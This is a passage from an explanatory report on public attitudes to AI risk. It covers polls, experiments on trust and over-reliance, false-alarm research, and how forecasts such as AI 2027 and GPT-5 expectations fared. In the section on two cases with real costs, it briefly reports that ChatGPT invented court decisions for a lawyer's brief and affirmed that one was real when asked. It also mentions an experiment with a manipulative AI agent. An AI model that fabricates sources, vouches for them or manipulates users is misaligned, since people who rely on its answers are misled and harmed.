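However, Quinnipiac's harm question is a poor measure of fear of extinction. A person who came to believe in September that AI might kill everyone in 2035 could reasonably still expect it to help with her work next week. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, does describe a rapid rise in concern. The warnings may therefore have changed how people see AI's risks without changing what they expect from it day to day. To test this properly, pollsters would have needed to ask Quinnipiac's question about human survival both before and after the warnings.

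Fear of catastrophe was already common in 2023. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) came out in mid-May, after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter but about two weeks before AI executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Warnings may have had more effect then, when many people were forming their first opinion of AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that extinction headlines can raise belief in the danger, at least briefly. But ChatGPT was spreading in the same months as the first warnings, so Pew's 14-point rise between 2022 and 2023 can't show how much either contributed.

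### Other countries

Attitudes are much more positive in parts of Asia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

People in all these countries could read about the warnings of 2023, so warnings alone can't explain why Americans are so much gloomier. Agreement had risen since 2022 in several of the more sceptical countries, by ten points in Germany and France and by four in the United States. The American rise covers the period when Pew's measure of concern jumped, which suggests that people can see more benefits in AI products while becoming more worried about AI.

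The gap between countries is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries such as China and Indonesia its respondents tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. They may have more to gain from AI than a farm worker without a computer.

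## Do exaggerated claims change how far people rely on AI systems?

How a company describes an AI system can change what users expect of it and how they rate it. There is much less evidence that exaggerated descriptions change whether users follow its answers. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior, such as accepting a chatbot's answer without checking it, so a survey about trust can't show how many people would accept a wrong answer.

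*Engaging with AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as following an AI system's incorrect suggestions too often, and under-reliance as following its correct ones too rarely. People with calibrated trust rely on a system about as much as its reliability for the task justifies.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user can always find the correct answer by looking it up, which takes ten minutes per question. From memory alone, she would get 60 right.

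| What the user does | Look-ups | Correct answers in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects every answer and uses her memory | 0 | 60 |
| Checks 20 answers at random | 20 | about 84 |
| Checks 60 answers at random | 60 | about 92 |
| Checks the 20 wrong answers | 20 | 100 |

If an AI system gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong, a person who checks 20 at random will find only about four of the mistakes. Checking the 20 wrong answers instead would catch every mistake with the same effort, and the person would still accept 80 answers unchecked. A general warning that AI makes mistakes can persuade people to check more, but they need to know where the system tends to fail in order to choose the right answers to check.

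### What warnings do to trust

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better warnings help people who use LLMs for health information. They registered their hypotheses in advance and showed 500 American adults the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. Of these, 116 saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read one of four sets of cards describing the risks of LLMs, with examples. The sets covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of why LLMs go wrong.

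People who read the cards trusted LLMs less for health information than people who saw only the standard line, averaging 2.73 and 3.13 respectively on a five-point scale. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, and explaining why LLMs go wrong made no clear difference. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM. Their average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a gap small enough to be chance. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

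The effect also depended on the task. The cards weakened people's preference for LLMs over ordinary web search when they had medical questions or needed help living with a condition. For emotional companionship, people preferred LLMs whether or not they had read the cards.

Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and were most confident that they could judge when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people. This result is less certain than the main one, because Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions and looked at several other traits in the same exploratory analysis.

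Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for excessive trust. That is plausible for the least informed participants, but they did not establish how much trust would have been right, and no participant had to decide whether to follow a particular answer. The experiment also varied warnings, not hype, and the finding that warnings lower trust doesn't necessarily mean that exaggerated claims raise it.

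People can also get better at using a system without any change in their trust rating. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people who saw warnings while using chatbots came to see the answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust rating didn't change. One participant still had fairly high trust but was more aware of when an answer needed checking. If she acts on that awareness, she moves closer to the last row of the table.

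Experiments that measure behaviour show how hard it is to help people judge when to rely on AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally failed to improve people's judgement of when to rely on the advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

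More targeted measures have done better. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), whenever users' trust was above eight out of ten, the software made them wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. *Engaging with AI* reports that showing the AI's confidence in its answer helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

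### Who is most willing to use AI?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in seven studies that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, although most people assume the opposite. The studies usually measured objective knowledge of AI with a multiple-choice test.

In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test of their knowledge of AI, then rated how willing they were to let a chatbot write their assignments. Students who got ten more questions right were, on average, about half a point less willing on a five-point scale. In another study, 401 people reported how often they had used AI tools in the previous six months, and those who knew less about AI had used them more. The pattern remained after Tully and colleagues controlled for general knowledge, attitudes to technology and the wish to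 do things for oneself.

They also compared 27 countries and found that people were more receptive to AI where AI expertise was less common. This is their weakest evidence, because the measure of expertise counted things like AI job titles and online programming activity, which are poor indicators of what an ordinary citizen knows.

People who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, possibly because it seems more magical to them. They may feel awe when a program writes a funny story, while someone who knows about training data sees a system reproducing patterns. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, this sense of magic accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link between knowledge and receptivity. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, the link reversed, and people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

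In a study of 1,000 people, participants who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and feared its effect on humanity more, but were still slightly more receptive to it. Quinnipiac's March poll suggested the opposite about fear, but it relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge. An advertisement that makes AI seem wondrous might therefore attract people who know less about it more than one that exaggerates its accuracy. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that stressing the "magic" of AI may also lead consumers to overestimate it.

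Willingness to use AI is different from over-reliance. A student who lets a chatbot draft a poem about Venice may read the draft carefully, while one who never uses it for poems may copy its dates for the First World War without checking them. Tully and colleagues' results suggest who is most exposed to the risk of over-reliance but don't show that these people accept more wrong answers.

### From a claim to a mistake

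Suppose a company says that its assistant reasons like an expert. The claim leads a user to expect expert answers, so she accepts doubtful statements and notices errors late. When she eventually sees an obvious error, she may be so disappointed that she stops using the assistant even for things it does well. Exaggeration could therefore cause over-reliance first and under-reliance later. Experiments support several parts of this account, but none has followed the same users through all of it.

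There is fairly good evidence that descriptions raise expectations. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI system would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty to help them do their best. No such system existed, and everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty. In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who believed in the AI expected to do better. In the second, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed AI, and rated their performance as better with it.

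Participants' error rate did not change significantly in either experiment. Kosch and colleagues found that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but people who are good at word puzzles presumably also expect to do well, so the expectations themselves may not have helped.

A follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), found that people expected an AI to improve their performance even when the researchers described it negatively. So people seem to have high expectations of AI already. Years of publicity may have created those expectations, but the experiment can't show where they came from. The result also suggests that a single label making modest claims about a product will not remove them.

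Descriptions also affect how people judge the system they are using. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, had people talk to a chatbot that offered mental health support. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the study split 310 participants into three groups. The researchers told one group that the chatbot was caring, another that it had no motives, and the third that it was manipulative. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early LLM, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple 1960s program.

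Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed the description they were given, compared with 79% of those given a neutral description and only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who thought the chatbot cared about them also found it more trustworthy and better at its job. They wrote to it more warmly, it replied more warmly, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so the description had more influence when the chatbot was capable enough to match it.

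This shows that a one-sentence introduction can change how people experience a chatbot, which is a good reason to worry about misleading descriptions. But the introductions described the chatbot's motives, not its abilities, and nobody measured whether users followed bad advice.

Other experiments show that people follow wrong advice from AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. Seeing a wrong answer from the AI raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points, from 51.6% to 66%, and the online group's by about 22, from 53.6% to 75.5%. Both groups got about half of these questions wrong without the AI's answer, so the AI doesn't account for most of the errors.

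The way an AI answer is written can affect how far people rely on it as much as advertising can. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citing sources was associated with less over-reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in AI answers without helping them distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A fluent answer may therefore cause over-reliance even in someone who has never heard any hype.

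Disappointment can then lead people to rely on AI systems too little. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which players read good or bad reviews of a video game before trying it. Good reviews raised players' ratings if the game lived up to them, but players who had expected a good game and didn't enjoy it judged it especially harshly. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed a similar reaction to software that gives advice in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Psychologists call the preference for a human over an algorithm "algorithm aversion".

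A bad experience with one AI system can also affect how people see other systems. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who dealt with a manipulative AI agent trusted AI in general less afterwards. Their intention to rely on the agent's advice fell by about half a standard deviation, but they rated its ethics 0.85 standard deviations lower, so people may still take advice from a system they distrust. Ordinary errors might have a smaller effect, because manipulation is worse than a mistake.

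People also under-rely on AI for reasons unrelated to hype. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

### Two cases with real costs

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His firm filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, he got the answer yes. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Schwartz said in court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine".

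He mistakenly expected ChatGPT to work like a search engine, which can return a bad source but doesn't usually invent one, so asking it to confirm its own citation seemed to him like a check. Looking up the cited case in a legal database would have exposed the error within minutes. Exaggerated claims may have contributed to his belief, but nothing in the incident shows that they did.

The costs of under-use are harder to see, because ignored advice rarely leads to a lawsuit. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li measured them at 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. After the companies introduced a test that scored applicants by how well they were likely to do, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule the scores, and those who seemed to overrule them most hired people who left sooner. The managers' confidence in their own judgement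 cost their employers money, because each departure meant recruiting and training a replacement.

The scoring system was much simpler than an LLM, and it isn't clear that the managers were reacting against hype. But the case shows that people can do worse by trusting software too little, which campaigns against AI hype rarely mention. A campaign that made people reject good advice as well as bad would only replace one kind of error with another.

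*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the economics of the used-car market to exaggerated claims about AI. When buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay a good car's price for either, and sellers of good cars may leave the market. Similarly, if every company claims that its AI is superb and users can't check, the makers of reliable systems may find it hard to persuade anyone to rely on their products. Trustworthy labels describing what a system can do might help, if users understand them.

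### Do warnings of superhuman AI raise trust in today's products?

People who call warnings of catastrophe marketing assume that the warnings make current products more attractive. No experiment appears to have tested this directly. A good test would randomly assign people to receive a warning about superhuman AI, an ordinary boast, or neither. Everyone would then use the same assistant, and researchers would count how many of its wrong answers each group accepted.

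The closest recent studies do not measure reliance on AI systems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varies the wording of texts about AI to test the effect of describing AI systems as if they were people. This is closer to varying hype than most research, but its questions concern responsibility for harm, loss of control, job losses, and how well safety tests work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. It covers how likely people thought a catastrophe was and how high a priority it should be, but not whether they trusted the chatbots they used.

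The best argument that exaggerated claims increase reliance on AI comes from Tully and colleagues' work on awe. If people are more willing to use AI when it fills them with awe, a warning that AI may soon surpass humanity could increase that willingness. Tully and colleagues also found that people can fear AI and still be willing to use it.

But those people seemed to be receptive in spite of their fear. When Tully and colleagues allowed for fear and for beliefs about AI's abilities, the link between low knowledge and receptivity became stronger. The health experiment also counts somewhat against the assumption, because information about risks lowered trust. Its cards described ordinary failures, though. Unlike a warning that chatbots give bad medical advice, a warning that their successors may take over the world makes the product sound powerful rather than weak.

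### Trust, perceived risk and support for slowing AI

Trust in AI also matters politically, since people who trust it may see less need to restrict it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined this link using the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023. Respondents said how much they trusted AI systems, AI companies and governments, and how far they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction or to harm them, other Americans or future generations.

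Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.79 for slowing AI development and 4.71 for bans on some advanced AI, including AI smarter than humans, both somewhat above the midpoint of 4. People who trusted AI systems more saw less risk in them (correlation −0.43). This correlation also fits poorly with the idea that fear makes products seem more trustworthy, but it comes from comparing different people, so it can't show how a warning would affect any of them.

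Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions on AI better than any kind of trust did. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar backgrounds, those who rated the risks 1.6 points higher (a typical difference between respondents) scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and almost one point higher on support for bans. Trust in AI systems predicted less support for both policies, but the link was about a third as strong. Trust in AI companies predicted less support for slowing AI, but once the researchers accounted for perceived risk, it had no clear link with support for bans.

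Bullock and colleagues also conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people who trust AI and its makers equally. Most respondents who trusted governments also trusted companies and AI systems, and overall, those who said they trusted governments more were less keen on slowing AI down.

If hype makes people trust AI products more, it could weaken support for slowing AI, while warnings could strengthen that support by raising perceived risk. The AIMS data fit this account, but they come from a single survey and can't establish causes. People who already dislike AI may rate its risks as high and favour a ban because of that dislike, not because a warning persuaded them. The risk measure also combines extinction with personal and social harm, so it can't show whether fear of superhuman AI or fear of ordinary harm increases support for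 restrictions more.

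## Do missed predictions make later warnings less credible?

People who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Some AI safety advocates worry that they will lose credibility this way if they talk of AGI by 2027 and it doesn't arrive. Critics already cite the failed forecasts of AI's early decades as a reason to ignore today's. Most research on the effect concerns weather warnings and alarm systems, and the results are mixed.

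### False alarms outside AI

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The economist Dan Sutter and a colleague compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different rates of false alarms. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas). The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* connects this result with the 2011 season, when almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. The forecaster James Spann has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people that year, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement.

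Survey results are less consistent. In one survey, people in counties with more false alarms responded less to tornado warnings, but did not think they had heard more false alarms. This suggests that a conscious loss of trust is not the whole explanation. Later surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states suggested that worries about public complacency were overblown. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When a tornado touches down ten miles away, for example, neighbours may differ on whether they were misled or lucky.

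Workplace alarms have a similar problem. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity to avoid missing a real danger. Most alarms are therefore false, and operators who hear many of them can lose trust and react more slowly. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites conflicting results from driving simulators. In some studies, drivers complied less with collision warnings that were often false, while in others false alarms made little difference. One study found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

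People may also forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed disaster. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* gives examples from volcanoes. In 1976 the authorities evacuated people living near La Soufrière in the Caribbean. The disaster they feared never came, but people later judged that the evacuation had been right. Failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism.

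### A danger that has never occurred

These findings apply only partly to AI. A tornado follows about one warning in four, so people in Alabama can learn from experience how often the warnings are right. Nobody has seen AI cause human extinction, and nobody would be left to learn from it. Every warning of extinction will therefore look like a false alarm for as long as anyone can check, however sound the reasoning. Forecasts of AGI are easier to score because people could survive its arrival, and smaller events such as the break-in at Hugging Face also provide some feedback.

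Unlike tornado warnings, which come from one agency, warnings about AI come from company heads, academics and bloggers who mean different things by AGI. If the date Musk predicted for AGI passes without it, that is no reason to trust Stuart Russell less, since Russell didn't give a date, but the public may not make this distinction. People also have more reason to resent a false alarm about AI, because slowing AI down could cost a great deal, while sheltering from a tornado takes a family half an hour. On the other hand, people find out within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but by the time an AGI forecast expires, most will have forgotten who made it and how confident they were.

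### How far should trust fall?

An example with invented numbers shows how much a listener should learn from a non-event. She starts with even odds that a forecaster is reliable. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI within five years, and it doesn't come. If the forecaster is reliable, this happens 20% of the time. If he is unreliable, it happens 90% of the time. Her belief that he is reliable should fall to

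(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18%.

Now suppose he had said 10% within ten years, and that the true chance was 1% if he was unreliable. The predicted event would fail to happen 90% of the time if he was reliable and 99% of the time if he wasn't, so her belief that he is reliable should fall only to about 48%.

| Forecast | Belief in reliability if AGI doesn't come | Belief in reliability if it does |
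|---|---|---|
| 80% within five years | 18% | 89% |
| 10% within ten years | 48% | 91% |

The modest forecaster deserves to keep nearly all his credibility after a quiet decade, because he said that a quiet decade was likely. But he also risked very little. He would gain about as much as the bold forecaster from being right, and it would take about sixteen quiet decades in a row to reduce a listener's belief in him to 18%. A modest forecast of a single distant event is almost impossible to refute in a lifetime, so a listener who wants to test him needs many forecasts about nearer events. If he gives 10% to each of a hundred developments, about ten should occur.

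Her loss of trust also applies only to him. If she had other reasons to expect AGI soon, his missed prediction shouldn't affect them, except that a few years have now passed without AGI.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Many users found it only a little better than the models they already had, and a fault in the software that chose which version should answer made it seem worse on the first day. Within days, OpenAI restored paying users' access to GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they preferred. Some commentators concluded that progress had stalled, and David Sacks said the predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong.

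The disappointment was fair given Altman's boast, but it was a poor measure of progress. OpenAI had released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users compared GPT-5 with models that were only months old. GPT-5 was a big improvement on GPT-4, scoring about twice as high on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Progress also continued afterwards. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

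### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* is unusual because it made enough numerical predictions to be graded. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The group had predicted that the best AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

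The AI Futures Project had an interest in the result when it graded its own forecast, but it chose a method that lowered its score. Counting its 15 predictions equally would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so it averaged over categories instead. It also admitted an error in a graph it had published. On METR's time horizons, AI kept pace with a central projection from the group's model but progressed at only 66% of the pace shown on the erroneous graph. The lower figure seems fairer, since readers saw the graph. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 also held up, but the group conceded that part of the text was already true when it was written, which made that part easy to predict.

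By then the forecasters had pushed their dates later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had predicted. The Croatian news site tportal relayed the Guardian's coverage under the headline *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?"). Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled, and that national policy rested on an idea with no sound basis.

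Part of this reaction came from a misunderstanding. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) that November, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had used the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Still, it was predictable that readers of a scenario called *AI 2027* would remember the year and not the distribution.

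In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the grade to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his central figure. The two grades are not strictly comparable because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where it had missed badly on SWE-bench. The update also lists several failures. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. The group's worst error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, at least on the survey it had chosen as its measure.

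The dates moved again on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The main reason for the forecast was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. If METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*.

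The evidence behind that reversal is hard to check. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws the opposite conclusion from data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's chart implied. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so both accounts could be accurate for the companies they cover.

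Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, even if that means frequent revisions, but these revisions suggest that the group's model was unreliable. Lifland and colleagues now infer a speed-up so large that, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave it less than a 4% chance by November. Either something very unlikely happened, or the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. The scenario's central prediction can't be judged yet, because 2027 hasn't begun.

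### Limits that AI soon passed

Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said in a podcast interview that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By spring 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam. He bet that no AI would get an A on five of six of his exams by early 2029. In March 2023, GPT-4 got an A on the midterm.

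A more recent example comes from mathematics. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in the field, and that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In AI Impacts' survey from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In September 2026 an AI system seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm the result. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

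Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, but he also published his own misses.

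Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated AI progress. Participants in a forecasting survey predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far away, because she doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it. A score of 94% on FrontierMath does not contradict this view. LeCun and Caplan, however, predicted specific limits that AI later passed. Todd agrees with the sceptics that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP, and Marcus was right that AGI would not arrive in 2025.

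Sceptics should also lose credibility when their forecasts are wrong. Marcus wrote that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and expressed no doubt. If he is wrong, he should lose far more credibility than someone who had called it unlikely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a better example of scepticism. It defines what Anthropic's prediction would mean in practice and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It also gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for predictions about what should happen along the way.

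### When a warning works

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning* describes this problem in public health. If officials act on a forecast of disease and no outbreak follows, people may doubt that there was a threat and pay less attention next time.

The most disputed example is the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, on finding and fixing the problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that the danger had been hype. They could point to countries such as Italy, which had prepared late and spent less but had hardly any trouble. Defenders of the effort replied that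 those countries relied less on computers and used software that others had already repaired. They could also point to failures where repairs had missed something, as in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome.

The Y2K danger was probably real, and some of the money spent on it was probably wasted. Engineers could test for failures in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, but there is no such test for AGI. On a smaller scale, it is also unclear whether OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent.

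If governments slow AI down and AGI comes late, the people who warned about it will look wrong partly because their warnings worked. The AI Futures forecasters deal with this by making their dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. That is reasonable, but it also gives them an excuse for missed dates, because there will always have been some slowdown. They can limit the excuse by saying in advance how much delay a measure should cause. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay the main milestones by a few weeks, which is too little to explain a forecast that was wrong by three years.

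### Should advocates stress short timelines?

Safety advocates disagree about how much to say about when AGI will arrive. The case for stressing short timelines is that people who believe them owe the public a plain warning, and that governments rarely act on a danger without a deadline. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development if AI systems with superhuman research ability are coming in 2027. If short timelines turned out to be right, advocates who had kept quiet to protect their reputations would have gained little by it.

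Others think the movement is damaging its credibility. The forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028* predicts that if 2028 feels "basically like it does today", advocates will say that timelines were a little longer than they thought but AGI is still just around the corner. The post has trouble defining what the quoted condition would mean. It compares the advocates' response to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. The comparison fits anyone who keeps postponing the date without lowering their confidence. Some advocates doubt there would be much backlash, because AI will probably keep improving visibly even if AGI is decades away.

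In a discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a commenter agrees that effective altruists will lose some credibility from false claims of imminent AGI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members work on AI risk.) But he thinks a 10% chance that current methods lead to AGI is more than enough to justify work on AI risk. If that is the real argument, advocates make their case easier to discredit by replacing it with "AGI by 2027", because 2027 passing without AGI would disprove that prediction but not the 10% claim.

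*Enough about AI timelines* argues that most updates to timelines don't affect what anyone should do, because a good measure works across a wide range of arrival dates. The blogger Zvi makes a similar point in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), though he thinks there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027. He also says that past failed predictions are not what matters, but they do matter to readers who can't assess the evidence themselves, because a forecaster's record is one of the few things they can check.

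Forecasters would meet most of these concerns by stating a range, conditions and observable signs. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues each gave three dates for the full automation of coding. Lifland put a 10% chance on it by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. This range reflects his uncertainty, but it spans 43 years and is hard to refute by itself. The group also says how much faster AI should be making programmers and how company revenue should grow if the forecast is on track. These signs make up for the wide range because outsiders can check at least the revenue within months.

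Research on warnings partly supports this approach. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people lose the most faith when they hear an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. It suggests describing a raised level of risk instead, as fire-danger ratings do. A high rating isn't wrong just because no fire starts that day. But the public knows what a forest fire is and roughly how often one happens, so a fire rating is easier to understand than a 10% chance of AGI.

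### Judging a warning now

Readers can look for several features without waiting to see whether a warning comes true:

- A date. Marcus's claim about Trump's second term has one, while "AGI is just around the corner" does not.
- A probability. Redwood Research's 6% tells readers how surprised it would be, and how much trust it should lose, if Anthropic turned out to be right.
- A mechanism. *AI 2027* describes AI speeding up AI research step by step, so readers can check whether the early steps are happening even if the dates slip.
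- Independent tests. The AI Security Institute tested what Mythos could do to a computer network. METR's estimate for Anthropic meets this standard less fully, because outsiders can't see most of the reasoning behind its claim about the cause.
- A cost to the speaker for being wrong. Caplan staked money on his prediction about exams, and a commenter on *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, but people who expect that can bet on the steps they think will come before it.
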